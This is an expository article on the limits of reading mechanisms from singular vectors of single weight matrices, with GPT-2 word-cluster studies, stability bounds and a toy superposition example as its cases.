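# Why singular vectors of isolated weight matrices can mislead about mechanisms

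## What singular vectors are, and what it takes to read a mechanism from them

The singular value decomposition (SVD) is a standard way to write a matrix as a sum of simpler matrices. Neural networks consist largely of matrices, whose numbers (weights) are set during training. Each matrix turns one list of numbers into another. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that uses these weights, and the values that flow through the network, to try to work out how the network arrives at its output. The SVD is an obvious tool for this because it applies to any matrix and needs no data. A researcher can decompose a single weight matrix and treat each piece as one thing the network does.

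Some researchers make that step explicitly. In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) decompose the matrices of transformers and write that singular vectors "isolate independent computational units embedded within a component". Whether they do depends on the network, since the SVD returns a set of directions even when those directions don't correspond to independent units.

### The decomposition

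A matrix W acts on a vector x to produce y = Wx. The SVD writes W as

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ

where r is the rank of W, the number of independent directions in its output. The v's (right singular vectors) have length one and stand at right angles to one another, and so do the u's (left singular vectors). The σ's (singular values) are positive numbers in descending order.

Applying a single rank-one term to x gives σu(v·x). The dot product v·x measures how much of x lies along v, and the term multiplies u by σ times that amount. As shorthand for this arithmetic, we say the term reads along v and writes along u. The left and right singular vectors swap roles in papers that put the vector first, writing y = xW, as Ahmad and colleagues do.

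The matrix W with rows (6, 8) and (4, −3) has two terms in its singular value decomposition. The first has σ₁ = 10, v₁ = (0.6, 0.8) and u₁ = (1, 0), and the second has σ₂ = 5, v₂ = (0.8, −0.6) and u₂ = (0, 1). For the input x = (1, 0), the dot product v₁ · x is 0.6, which σ₁ scales to 6, so the first term outputs 6u₁ = (6, 0). The dot product v₂ · x is 0.8, which σ₂ scales to 4, so the second term outputs 4u₂ = (0, 4). The outputs sum to (6, 4), which equals Wx.

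Keeping the first k terms of the SVD and dropping the rest gives an approximation to W that no other matrix of rank k or less can improve on, measured by the sum of squared differences between entries. Eckart and Young proved this in 1936. In the example, the first term alone is the matrix with rows (6, 8) and (0, 0). Its squared error is 4² + 3² = 25, while the squared entries of W sum to 125, and no rank-one matrix has a smaller error. This makes the SVD excellent for compressing a table of numbers, but the guarantee doesn't take into account the inputs the network actually receives or what happens to the output afterwards.

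The same W is also the sum of two different rank-one terms. One reads the first input coordinate and writes (6, 4), and the other reads the second and writes (8, −3). If the network kept one meaningful quantity on each input coordinate, this second sum would better describe what it does. The SVD cannot return it, because (6, 4) and (8, −3) are not orthogonal. Any matrix of rank two or more has infinitely many such sums, and the SVD requires one whose input directions are orthogonal to each other and whose output directions are too. The analyst imposes this requirement by choosing the SVD, and the directions the network uses may not satisfy it.

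The decomposition also has no more terms than the rank of the matrix, however many distinct quantities pass through it. The terms are ordered by singular value σ, but a term with a large σ contributes little if real inputs seldom point along its right singular vector v, and a term with a small σ may carry the distinction that determines the output.

The SVD also assumes a fixed measure of length, in which one unit along any coordinate counts the same as one unit along any other. Suppose we doubled the first coordinate of x at an earlier step in the network and halved the first column of W to compensate. Every output would stay the same, but the new matrix, with rows (3, 8) and (2, −3), would have singular values of about 8.8 and 2.8 instead of 10 and 5, and its left singular vectors would be rotated by about 15°.

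Rotating the input or output space is harmless by comparison, because the singular vectors in that space rotate with it and the singular values don't change. This is an advantage over inspecting coordinates one by one, at least where the coordinate axes have no special meaning.

The readings along two orthogonal directions can rise and fall together on every input the network sees, so orthogonality does not guarantee independence. If all the inputs to the example matrix were multiples of (1, 1), the readings along v₁ and v₂ would always be in the ratio 7 to 1, and the data would give no reason to treat them as separate signals.

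### Signs, ties and near-ties

Even when all these conditions hold, the matrix does not always determine its singular vectors. In the mildest case, only the sign is ambiguous. Flipping the signs of both u and v leaves σuvᵀ unchanged, so (−0.6, −0.8) and (−1, 0) are an equally valid first pair in the example, and which pair the software prints depends only on its algorithm. This matters because many properties of a text are either present or absent and have no natural opposite. A direction might represent "this text is in French" while its reverse represents nothing in particular, and the SVD does not show which of the two is meaningful.

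Ties are worse. Suppose σ₁ = σ₂ = σ. Choose any angle θ and mix the two left vectors:

u₁′ = cos θ u₁ + sin θ u₂, u₂′ = −sin θ u₁ + cos θ u₂

If we mix v₁ and v₂ in the same way, the cross terms in u₁′v₁′ᵀ + u₂′v₂′ᵀ cancel, and the sum equals u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ. Every θ therefore gives a valid SVD of the same matrix. The matrix determines only the plane that the two vectors span, so the choice of perpendicular unit vectors within that plane is arbitrary. The identity matrix is the extreme case, because any full set of perpendicular unit vectors can serve as its singular vectors.

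Exact ties hardly ever occur in trained weights, but near-ties behave almost as badly. Compare these two matrices:

| | First row | Second row | Leading singular vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1.00, 0) | (0, 0.99) | (1, 0) |
| B | (1.00, 0.01) | (0.01, 0.99) | (0.85, 0.53) |

For any input of length one, the outputs of A and B differ by at most 0.01, about one percent, but their leading singular vectors are about 32° apart. (Both matrices are symmetric with positive eigenvalues, so each matrix's left and right singular vectors coincide, and the angle follows from tan 2θ = 2 × 0.01 / (1.00 − 0.99) = 2.) Someone who gave the leading vector of A a meaning would have to give the leading vector of B a different one, even though the two matrices are nearly the same map.

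The monograph *Spectral Methods for Data Science* (2020) gives a purer version. Let A have 1 + ε and 1 − ε on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and let B have 1 on the diagonal and ε off it. The leading vectors are then 45° apart for every positive ε, no matter how small. What counts is the size of the change relative to the gap between the singular values, and a theorem that Wedin published in 1972 makes this general. Let E be the change to the matrix, and let ‖E‖ be the longest output that E produces from an input of length one. In the form that the monograph derives, if ‖E‖ is less than about 0.29 times the gap σᵣ − σᵣ₊₁, then the space spanned by the first r singular vectors, on either side, moves by at most

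2‖E‖ / (σᵣ − σᵣ₊₁)

For r = 1, this is the distance between the old leading vector and the new one, once their signs agree. In the table, the change and the gap are both 0.01, so the condition fails and the theorem gives no bound. If the second singular value of A were 0 instead of 0.99, the same change could move the leading vector by at most 0.02, or just over 1°. A vector further down the order needs a clear gap between its singular value and both the next larger and the next smaller ones.

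A singular vector is a poor candidate for a unit of computation if its singular value is close to others, even when the subspace spanned by that group of vectors is stable. Training starts from random weights and stops at a somewhat arbitrary point, and a small difference in either could produce different singular vectors spanning nearly the same subspace.

### The parts of a transformer

Most of the matrices discussed here come from transformer language models. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) at the AI company Anthropic developed the usual description of them for this purpose in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*.

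Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. An embedding matrix turns each token into a vector, which becomes the initial value of the residual stream at that token's position. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Each layer reads from the stream by multiplying it with a weight matrix, and writes by adding its result back in. At any depth, the stream is the original embedding plus everything that earlier layers have added. It has no "privileged basis" (Elhage and colleagues' term), meaning that one could rotate the stream, together with all the matrices that read from or write to it, without changing the model's behavior. The SVD is most attractive in this setting because it finds the same directions however the basis is rotated.

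A layer's output matters only to the extent that later components use it. Elhage and colleagues express this with "virtual weights", the product of a later layer's input matrix and an earlier layer's output matrix. The direction with the largest singular value in the earlier matrix may still contribute nothing to this product.

Layers come in two kinds, attention and MLP. An attention layer moves information between token positions and consists of several heads working in parallel. Each head has a query matrix W_Q, a key matrix W_K, a value matrix W_V and an output matrix W_O. Write xᵢ for the stream at the position that is attending and xⱼ for the stream at a position it might attend to. The head computes the score

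xᵢᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K xⱼ

for each available j, divides by a constant, and converts the scores into positive weights Aᵢⱼ that add up to one (the softmax function). Then it adds the sum over j of Aᵢⱼ W_O W_V xⱼ to the stream at position i.

The four matrices appear only in two products. The QK matrix, W_QᵀW_K, determines where the head attends, and the OV matrix, W_O W_V, determines what it copies from there. Both are as wide as the residual stream, but their rank cannot exceed the head dimension, which is often 64 or 128. A rank-one term of the OV matrix reads along v at position j and writes along u at position i. The QK matrix writes nothing into the stream. Each of its terms adds σ(u·xᵢ)(v·xⱼ) to the attention score, so u and v are both reading directions, one for each position. The term raises the score when both dot products are positive and also when both are negative, so the sign ambiguity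 matters here.

An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer works on each position separately. It computes W₂ f(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, where b₁ and b₂ are constant vectors and f is a nonlinear function that acts on one number at a time. The original transformer used ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The numbers that f acts on are the layer's neurons, and there are typically four times as many of them as the stream has dimensions. The axes do have a special meaning here, because rotating the input to f and undoing the rotation on its output would generally change the result.

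Before a layer reads the stream, a normalization step rescales the vector to a standard size. Elhage and colleagues leave this step out of their equations because, apart from a scale factor that varies with the input, it can be merged into the neighbouring weights. However, merging can change the singular vectors of those weights. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Since all layers write into the same stream, an analyst can also multiply any direction in it by the unembedding matrix and list the tokens that score highest. Researchers used this method to find clusters of related words in the singular vectors of GPT-2 medium, an OpenAI model from 2019.

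### What counts as finding a mechanism

A feature is a property of the input that the network both represents as a direction in its activations (the values that flow through it) and uses. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), likewise requires that a feature's activation be "predictive of, and causally relevant to," the concept it stands for. But it defines features more broadly, to include curved structures as well as straight directions. The hypothesis that directions are enough to describe features has a good deal of support and a growing list of counterexamples. A single singular vector is a direction, so it cannot match a feature of any other shape.

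Even if all features are directions, a network may represent more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap, which is called superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated this in small ReLU networks but left open how far the result applies to real ones, and Barez and colleagues still class it as a hypothesis for large language models. They point out that its most familiar sign, neurons that respond to several unrelated concepts, can arise without it. If superposition is common, it is a problem for the SVD. A space of d dimensions has room for only d perpendicular directions, so the singular vectors of a matrix cannot correspond one to one with a larger set of overlapping features that it reads or writes.

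A mechanism is a part of the network's computation that does an identifiable job and whose removal or change has the predicted effect on behaviour. It can span several matrices. For example, a head that copies a name uses its QK matrix to find the name and its OV matrix to move it, and then a later part of the network has to read the result. The SVD of any one matrix involved describes only a single step.

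A causal test changes or removes a direction while the network runs and measures the effect on the output. Barez and colleagues distinguish two basic kinds, ablation and patching. Ablation removes a component, and if the behaviour disappears, the component was necessary for it. Patching copies an activation from a run with the relevant information into a run without it, and if the behaviour appears, that activation was sufficient.

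A reading of a singular vector tracks a mechanism if it predicts what the network does both on real inputs and under a causal test. If the direction looks meaningful, that also supports the reading, but less strongly.

An experiment on a related method showed how weak this evidence is. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) examined sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. The researchers trained these autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of matching mean and variance. A large language model described each direction in a sample, and a scoring procedure measured how well the description predicted where the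 direction was active. In many settings, especially in the larger models, the random networks scored about as well as the trained ones. The scores fell to chance only when the researchers fed in fresh noise for every token.

A random network has learned nothing, so the descriptions presumably reflected structure in the text itself, which random matrices pass along. The directions from random networks tended to respond to a single token or a few, while those from the later layers of trained networks were more varied, so a finer measure could distinguish the two. Heap and colleagues did not study singular vectors, but the warning applies to any method whose main evidence is that people or models can name what it finds.

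Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, using computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions, where evidence on a lower rung does not support a claim on a higher one. Their example is refusal, when a chatbot declines to answer a harmful request. If activations at some layer correlate with refusal, that shows only that refusal can be decoded from that layer. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, that shows the intervention works under the conditions tested, but not that one has found *the* refusal mechanism.

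Ahmad and colleagues test singular vectors by intervening on the model. They attach an adjustable weight between 0 and 1 to every singular direction in every head and MLP layer, then train these weights to keep the model's predictions intact while switching off as many directions as possible. On standard tasks, such as working out which of two people in a sentence receives something, a sparse subset of directions is enough to stay close to the original model. This is considerably better evidence than a list of suggestive words, but it most directly supports the role of the subspace that the surviving directions span. To show that the individual singular vectors are the units of the mechanism, one would also want to see other sets of directions within the same matrices do worse.

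Causal tests can mislead as well. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) cites work in which patching a subspace changed the output through "a dormant parallel pathway" rather than the subspace under study. This can happen when a direction blends two components: one that varies with the input but that no later layer reads, and one that later layers read but that stays constant on ordinary inputs. Patching along the direction changes the dormant component, so the output changes as predicted and the direction looks like the mechanism, although the network never uses it that way. Such a direction can pass the causal half of the standard. The other half, prediction on real inputs, therefore has to include checking that the component later layers read varies on those inputs.

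## Word clusters in GPT-2's singular vectors

The practice of interpreting singular vectors spread from a 2022 study by Beren Millidge and Sid Black of Conjecture, an AI safety company. They worked mostly on GPT-2 medium, which has 24 blocks (numbered from 0), each with a 16-head attention layer and an MLP layer. When they decomposed the matrices of the later blocks and translated the singular vectors into words, the words for most vectors seemed to share a theme.

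### From a vector to a list of words

The SVD of one attention head's OV matrix has 64 terms, because the head dimension is 64, and each term writes along a vector u in the residual stream. Multiplying u by the unembedding matrix gives a score for each of the model's roughly 50,000 tokens, and the highest-scoring tokens are the reading of u. The sign of a singular vector is arbitrary, so −u has a reading too. The same method works on the vectors u of an MLP layer's output matrix W₂, but the input matrix W₁ reads from the stream, so there the method uses its vectors v.

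In *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022) had explained the reasoning behind this token reading, which treats the stream at any depth "as if it were the output of the last layer", and extended it from activations to weights. For a writing vector u, a token's score is the amount by which one extra unit of u would raise that token's final score, provided that nothing between the write and the output reacts to it.

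Reading vectors need one more step. Let E be the matrix whose columns are the token vectors, and let E′ be a right inverse, so that EE′ = I. If x̂ = Eᵀx is the list of token scores for the stream x, then

v · x = (E′v) · x̂

so the weights that v gives to the tokens are the entries of E′v. In practice, Dar and colleagues use Eᵀv instead, because the top tokens from an exact inverse represented the whole vector badly. The word lists for reading vectors therefore involve an approximation that the lists for writing vectors do not.

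Dar and colleagues also leave out biases and normalization, reasoning that normalization changes a vector's length but not its direction. But GPT-2's normalization also multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor, which changes the direction, and the effect on word lists can be large. Molina (2023), in *Traveling Words*, ranked the tokens of the smallest GPT-2 by vector length, which matters because long vectors produce large scores more easily. Rare tokens such as "SPONSORED" came first, and "for", "in" and "at" came last. When Molina included the factors and biases of the final normalization, "the", the comma and "and" were at the top.

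A list of top tokens also leaves out much of the vector. Millidge and Black built a search tool that converts a list of words into a direction and looks for singular vectors close to it. When they gave it a singular vector's own top tokens, the resulting direction had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with that vector, so it accounted for about a quarter of the vector's squared length.

### The clusters

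Millidge and Black first tried token reading on individual MLP neurons and got mostly muddled lists. The singular vectors gave much cleaner ones. In head 10 of block 22, the first vector gave only very common words, but the later ones mostly related to reading, writing and media. The second gave words about writing, the third and fourth about recordings, the fifth and sixth about journals and newspapers, and the seventh about social media. Head 5 of block 19 covered law, with separate vectors for lawsuits, prisons, insurance and marriages. Head 3 of block 22 had no overall theme, but individual vectors had themes such as frost, rain and dogs. Some other heads gave mostly punctuation or noise.

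They estimated that about 70–80% of the top 50 singular vectors in the later blocks were interpretable. To get a firmer count, they labelled the top 40 vectors of every MLP input matrix by hand, 960 in total, which took about six hours, or some 22 seconds each. They counted a vector as interpretable if roughly 70–80% of its tokens fitted one theme, and rejected doubtful cases and obvious mixtures. The share of interpretable vectors was highest around blocks 15 to 22 and fell smoothly toward the earlier blocks. By about block 5 most vectors were uninterpretable, and the interpretable ones more often concerned parts of speech or fragments of words.

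To cover more models, they had GPT-3 name the theme of each list, or say that it had none, and used a second prompt to check the answer. Among the top 30 vectors of each MLP matrix in GPT-2 small, medium and large, about 70–80% passed this check.

### What did not fit

The first singular vector, along which the matrix acts most strongly, usually had no topic. The most common tokens were at one end and the rarest at the other. Brown, who had decomposed the weights of image networks, reported something similar in a comment on the study. In the image classifier VGG-16, the top direction tended to respond to a fur-like texture that many classes share.

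Some of this may come from the unembedding matrix rather than the heads. Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, decomposed the unembedding matrices of three newer models. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the list for the first singular vector consisted of punctuation and words like "and" and "the". The first singular value was 1.9 times the second in that model, 3.8 times in Gemma-2-2B, and 5.9 times in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Token reading multiplies every vector by an unembedding matrix, so a modest component along that matrix's dominant direction can dominate the resulting list.

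For Gemma's first singular vector, Miyashita listed tokens that were archaic spellings with the long s, and infers that old books had a dominant influence on the matrix. But Miyashita listed tokens from only one end of each vector. Since the sign is arbitrary, these rare tokens could equally be the rare end of an axis running from common to rare tokens.

A vector without a topic may still contribute a lot to the model's output. Molina found that, in the last block of the smallest GPT-2, the heads promoting "the", "and" and the comma produced the longest output vectors.

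Both ends of a singular vector could also carry content. In one head, Millidge and Black found a vector with words about fire at one end and words about ice at the other. In other cases, the two ends held two aspects of a single topic. A term σuvᵀ writes along +u when v·x is positive and along −u when it is negative, so one singular vector can carry two features. Some vectors mixed several unrelated concepts at the same end, which Millidge and Black counted as failures and as evidence against a simple picture of one concept per direction.

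The two sets of labels also disagreed. In the hand labels, the first vector was hard to interpret, the middle ranks were the most interpretable, and interpretability declined at later ranks. In GPT-3's labels, interpretability stayed flat through the first 30 ranks, which Millidge and Black called "a major inconsistency". Their prompt may partly explain this. One of its worked examples is a list containing "the", "and", a comma and a bracket, with the model answer that most of these words are prepositions, although only five of the fifteen entries are. This would have encouraged GPT-3 to find a theme in the lists that the human labellers judged uninterpretable at rank one. It doesn't explain why GPT-3's labels showed no decline at later ranks. The likelier cause there is GPT-3's tendency to invent themes, which Millidge and Black said their second prompt only partly corrected.

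### Deleting a vector

Millidge and Black also edited the model by deleting individual singular vectors. Subtracting σuvᵀ from a matrix removes one term and leaves the others unchanged. They deleted the "fire" vector of head 3 in block 22 and gave the model a prompt that strongly cued the word "fire". The log-probability of "fire" fell substantially more than when they deleted other vectors of the same head. Deleting the "ice" vector raised the log-probability of "fire". A single deletion rarely changed the model's overall behavior, which they attributed to similar processing in many other parts of the model.

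This is causal evidence, but the arithmetic nearly guarantees the result. Block 22 is the second to last, so most of what a head writes there probably reaches the unembedding matrix with little change. Deleting a term that writes along u therefore lowers the scores of the tokens at the top of u's list whenever the input has a positive reading along v. The same would hold if one replaced W with W − wwᵀW to remove any other direction w in the head's output space with "fire" at the top of its list. The experiment confirms that token readings predict direct effects in a late block, but it did not compare the singular vectors with other directions that could have passed the same test.

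### What the random matrix leaves open

As a control, Millidge and Black applied token reading to random Gaussian matrices and found no semantic structure, so not every direction in the stream gives a sensible list of words. But unlike a trained matrix, a random one has arbitrary singular vectors that span an arbitrary 64-dimensional space. A trained head could write into a space full of related word directions, and then many vectors in that space would give sensible lists, whether or not they were singular vectors.

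A better control would keep the same space but use different vectors to span it. It would take a matrix U, whose columns are the head's writing vectors, and multiply it by a random rotation R. A labeller would then see the token lists for the columns of U and UR without knowing which is which. If the singular vectors are special, the rotated lists should look like mixtures. Suppose one vector gives the tokens scores a and another gives them scores b. Rotating the pair by 45° produces the scores (a + b)/√2 and (b − a)/√2, so the first new list draws on the top of both old ones. But people might not notice the mixing. In the head associated with reading and media, a blend of "recordings" and "newspapers" could easily pass as a single theme.

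No published study appears to have run this comparison on OV or MLP matrices, although Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) prove in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* that the singular vectors of QK matrices match features under certain conditions. Millidge and Black conceded under their own post that the network might do its semantic processing along an intermediate direction composed of several singular vectors, and that their method could not rule this out.

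The closest available studies address other questions. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, a 2026 paper on single neurons, searches for rotations that yield readable token lists, so it doesn't measure how readable a typical rotation would be. Manvi and Tajreen (2026), in *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD*, compare the singular vectors of whole matrices in Gemma-2-2B with random directions and with singular vectors computed separately for blocks of columns. In the attention output matrix of layer 12, a direction from the column blocks captured on average about 20% of the energy in the layer's actual output, against 9% for a singular vector of the whole matrix. However, the test favours the blocks, because their vectors can overlap and so count the same energy several times. The singular vectors of the whole matrix are orthogonal, so with the default setting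 of eight directions per method, they cannot average more than 12.5%.

A commenter on Millidge and Black's post pointed out that latent semantic analysis, an older method for searching documents, gives a similar result. It applies the SVD to a table of how often each word occurs in each document, and the resulting dimensions are interpretable, often with meaningful opposite ends. Word statistics alone can therefore produce such clusters, without a neural network. The commenter added that the dimensions are interpretable at least after a varimax rotation, which rotates the singular vectors within their subspace to make them easier to read. If the same is true of a head's output space, the singular vectors may not be its most readable basis.

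We can also read the space without choosing a basis. For GPT-2 small, *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) projects each token's unembedding vector onto the whole subspace of a head's weights and scores the token by the length of the projection. That length is the same for the bases U and UR. The resulting list of tokens describes only the head as a whole, which is as much as the random-matrix control supports.

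### Near-equal values and the limit of rank

Another commenter noticed that nearly all the singular values in the published plot for an OV matrix seemed to be either about 10 or about 0. Vectors with nearly equal singular values are close to arbitrary within their span, so this would have undermined the individual word lists. The reply was that the plot was misleading because it continued past rank 64, where the values drop to practically zero, and on a logarithmic scale that drop made the earlier values look flat. Millidge and Black replotted the first 64 values, which fell roughly exponentially to about 0.6, with none very close to its neighbour.

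The new plot rules out exact ties, but the gaps between singular values are still small. If the values fell steadily from 10 to 0.6, each would be about 4% below the one before. In the middle of the order, the gap between neighbouring values would then be only about 1% of the largest singular value, and a change to the matrix of that size could thoroughly mix the neighbours' vectors. The first few values fell faster than this, so their vectors are less easily mixed. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* also reports that the singular values of OV matrices are more uniform in the middle layers than in the late ones. The individual vectors are therefore probably least stable in the middle layers and somewhat better defined in the late ones, where Millidge and Black found their clearest clusters.

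Another objection was that matrix rank limits how many directions the SVD can return. If a model with a 768-dimensional stream used 10,000 feature directions, the SVD could return at most 768 of them. Millidge and Black agreed, but suggested that where a network packs related features close together, a singular vector might capture a useful average of them. They said they were already trying sparse coding, which can return more vectors than there are dimensions.

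The commenter predicted that OV matrices, which have low rank, would be easier to interpret than MLP matrices because they handle fewer features. The study's results were mixed. MLP matrices combined more unrelated topics, but their singular vectors remained interpretable past the 50th, by which point those of OV matrices no longer were. By about the 100th, the MLP vectors had become uninterpretable too, so about nine-tenths of an MLP matrix's 1,024 directions had no clear interpretation.

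### Early blocks and the layers in between

Token reading goes straight from a vector to the output vocabulary and skips every layer in between. Suppose a head in block ℓ adds a small amount of u to the stream. Each later block k responds to the change and adds something of its own, approximately Jₖ times whatever arrives, where the matrix Jₖ depends on the input. Leaving aside the MLP layer of block ℓ itself, the change that reaches the end of GPT-2 medium is

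(I + J₂₃) … (I + Jℓ₊₁) u

Token reading sets every J to zero, which omits one later block when reading block 22 and eighteen when reading block 5. The approximation is also better near the end because the last layers often barely change the stream, according to earlier observations that Dar and colleagues cite.

So the finding that most vectors are unreadable by about block 5 has two possible explanations. Early matrices may have no nameable directions, or they may write in a form that only later layers can use. For example, an early head might record on each token which word came before it, so that a later head can find repeated phrases. The direction it writes along would have a specific function even though its word list would be meaningless. Manvi and Tajreen's steering experiments are consistent with the second explanation, since token readings in Gemma-2 predicted the effect of adding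 a direction much better in the last layer than in most of the early ones.

Molina found the same trend with depth in the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 blocks. In block 0, no head's OV singular vectors showed an interpretable pattern. In block 5, one head did, with terms from politics and chemistry, and in block 11, nine of the twelve heads did. Molina listed words for both the reading and writing sides of each term. In a head related to jobs and industries, "Dairy" on the reading side was paired with "USDA" on the writing side, and "trading" was paired with "Sales".

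Molina also multiplied the vectors of 100 common nouns by the heads' matrices and read off the results. In the last block, the OV matrices produced the same themes as their singular vectors. This supports the interpretations of the late singular vectors with actual inputs, though only with single words out of context. In block 0, the QK matrices gave orderly results even though the OV singular vectors did not. Three heads matched a word with itself, and another matched "time" with "space" and "lunch", which precede it in compounds. Early heads therefore clearly do something that the word lists for their OV matrices did not show.

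One way around the problem is to label a direction by the text that activates it. In *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026) treat the singular vectors of attention heads as features of the residual stream and label them automatically. They also measured how much each of 800 words shifts a model's answers to 150 questions, and report that the more informative words have larger components along the directions that OV matrices read. Neither step uses the unembedding matrix to interpret the singular vectors. But such automatic labels also need a control, since Heap and colleagues found that they score similarly for trained networks and networks with random weights.

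### Combinations of concepts in place of nearest words

Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, kept the singular vectors but replaced the word lists. They studied CLIP, a pair of networks that map images and captions into one shared space, so one can compare a direction from the image network with any phrase. They argue that a list of nearest phrases can reduce a vector for "a red apple" to "apple" or "red" alone. Their method builds the vector up from several phrases, all with positive weights. It picks the phrase closest to the vector, subtracts that phrase's contribution, and picks the next one by its match with the remainder plus a bonus for resembling the phrases already chosen. For one vector it returned "two girls", "doublepack", "two combatants", "comedy duos" and "two credit cards". These phrases evidently share the idea of a pair, which no single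 one of them would have conveyed.

Nearest-phrase lists were coherent but reconstructed the vectors poorly, even with 50 phrases. Without the bonus, the method reconstructed them well but chose largely unrelated phrases. The full method fell between the two on both coherence and reconstruction. Its coherence scores are partly circular, because the bonus rewards similar phrases and a language model then grades their similarity. The reconstructions are better evidence. When Gentile and colleagues substituted them for the original singular vectors in the last layer, image classification accuracy hardly changed.

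They also tested edits on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which the background often doesn't match the bird's habitat. They zeroed the singular values of all vectors whose phrases described backgrounds. They compared the result with deleting the same number of vectors at random and with an earlier method that removes whole heads.

| Edit | Overall accuracy (%) | Accuracy on the worst group (%) |
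|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5 | 47.9 |
| Random singular vectors removed | 72.0 | 45.1 |
| Whole heads removed | 81.8 | 68.0 |
| Background singular vectors removed | 82.7 | 70.6 |

The labels were good enough to find the vectors that carried background information, and random deletions did not help. On the worst group, though, removing whole heads was enough to gain 20.1 of the 22.7 points. Within a head, zeroing a set of terms deletes everything the head writes into the space spanned by their u's, and any other basis of that space would give the same edit. The remaining 2.6 points therefore suggest that the method separated background from other content within heads at the level of subspaces. The random deletions could not test whether a rotated set of vectors would have separated them equally well.

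## Five features in two dimensions

Nobody has a list of GPT-2's true features, so nobody can check its singular vectors against one. *Toy Models of Superposition* introduced a network small enough to allow that check. The network takes a list x of feature values, compresses it into fewer dimensions, and tries to restore it:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each input coordinate is one feature, and column i of W is the direction that represents feature i in the compressed space. The training inputs are sparse, meaning that most features are zero in any one input. If the inputs are sparse enough, the network learns to use superposition. With five features in two dimensions, the columns of W often point to the corners of a regular pentagon.

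### The pentagon

Suppose all five columns have length one and neighbours are 72° apart. If the first column is (1, 0), the rows of W are

(1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31) and (0, 0.95, 0.59, −0.59, −0.95)

The left singular vectors of W are the eigenvectors of WWᵀ, and the singular values are the square roots of its eigenvalues. The squares in each row add up to 2.5 and the two rows are orthogonal, so

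WWᵀ = 2.5·I

and both singular values are √2.5, or about 1.58. This is an exact tie, so any perpendicular pair of unit vectors in the plane will do, and the pair that the software happens to print has no special relation to the five columns.

The singular values also don't determine how many features there are. Two perpendicular columns of length 1.58 give the same WWᵀ, and so do seven evenly spaced columns of length 0.85. With the two perpendicular columns, the network would have only two features and no superposition.

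The right singular vectors don't help either. If u₁ = (1, 0), then v₁ = (0.63, 0.20, −0.51, −0.51, 0.20), which mixes all five features. The two rank-one terms add up to W exactly, but neither corresponds to a feature. The same limit applies to an attention head that handles more features than it has dimensions.

### One longer column

An exact tie is an artificial case. Suppose the column for feature 1 has length 1.2 and the other four still have length one. Then WWᵀ becomes diag(2.94, 2.5), the singular values are 1.71 and 1.58, and the singular vectors are unique apart from their signs. These are their cosine similarities with the five feature directions:

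| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u₁ | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| u₂ | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.59 | −0.59 | −0.95 |

The first singular vector points exactly along feature 1. The network has no axis that opposes features 2 and 5, but the second vector makes them look like opposites, with one at each end, much like the fire-and-ice vector in GPT-2. Features 2 and 5 are 144° apart, and so are four other pairs, including features 2 and 4. Features 2 and 5 stand out only because they are the neighbours of feature 1, which makes the line between them perpendicular to it. If feature 3 were the long one, features 2 and 4 would look like the opposites.

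A causal test shows that u₂ is not an axis for features 2 and 5. If it were, deleting its term would damage only those two features, but it also damages features 3 and 4. The deletion leaves W with only its first row. The weight from each feature to its own output falls from 1 to 0.10 for features 2 and 5, and from 1 to 0.65 for features 3 and 4. The weight between features 3 and 4 rises from 0.31 to 0.65, and the network then gives identical outputs for the two. By contrast, deleting the second column of W removes feature 2 and leaves the other four intact.

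The match between u₁ and feature 1 is also fragile. If feature 2 also has length 1.2, then by symmetry the leading singular vector lies halfway between features 1 and 2, at 36°. Its sign is arbitrary, so it can equally be drawn at 216°, which is exactly the direction of feature 4, one of the three shorter columns. An analyst who expected the largest singular value to mark the most strongly represented feature would wrongly pick feature 4.

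### Interference weights

The entries of WᵀW are the toy model's effective weights between features. With five dimensions, this product could be the identity matrix, so that each feature maps only to itself. In the pentagon, the diagonal entries are still 1, but each feature also has a weight of 0.31 to each of its two neighbours and −0.81 to each of the two features further away.

The ReLU and the bias can cancel the effect of these extra weights as long as the inputs are sparse. If only feature 1 is active, with a value of 1, the five outputs before the bias are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. A bias of −0.31 brings features 2 and 5 to zero, and the ReLU removes the negative values. The final output is 0.69 for feature 1 and zero for the rest. (Longer columns could raise the 0.69 to 1.) But if features 1 and 3 are both active with a value of 1, their directions sum to a vector that points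 along feature 2. The network then outputs 0.31 for feature 2 and zero for features 1 and 3.

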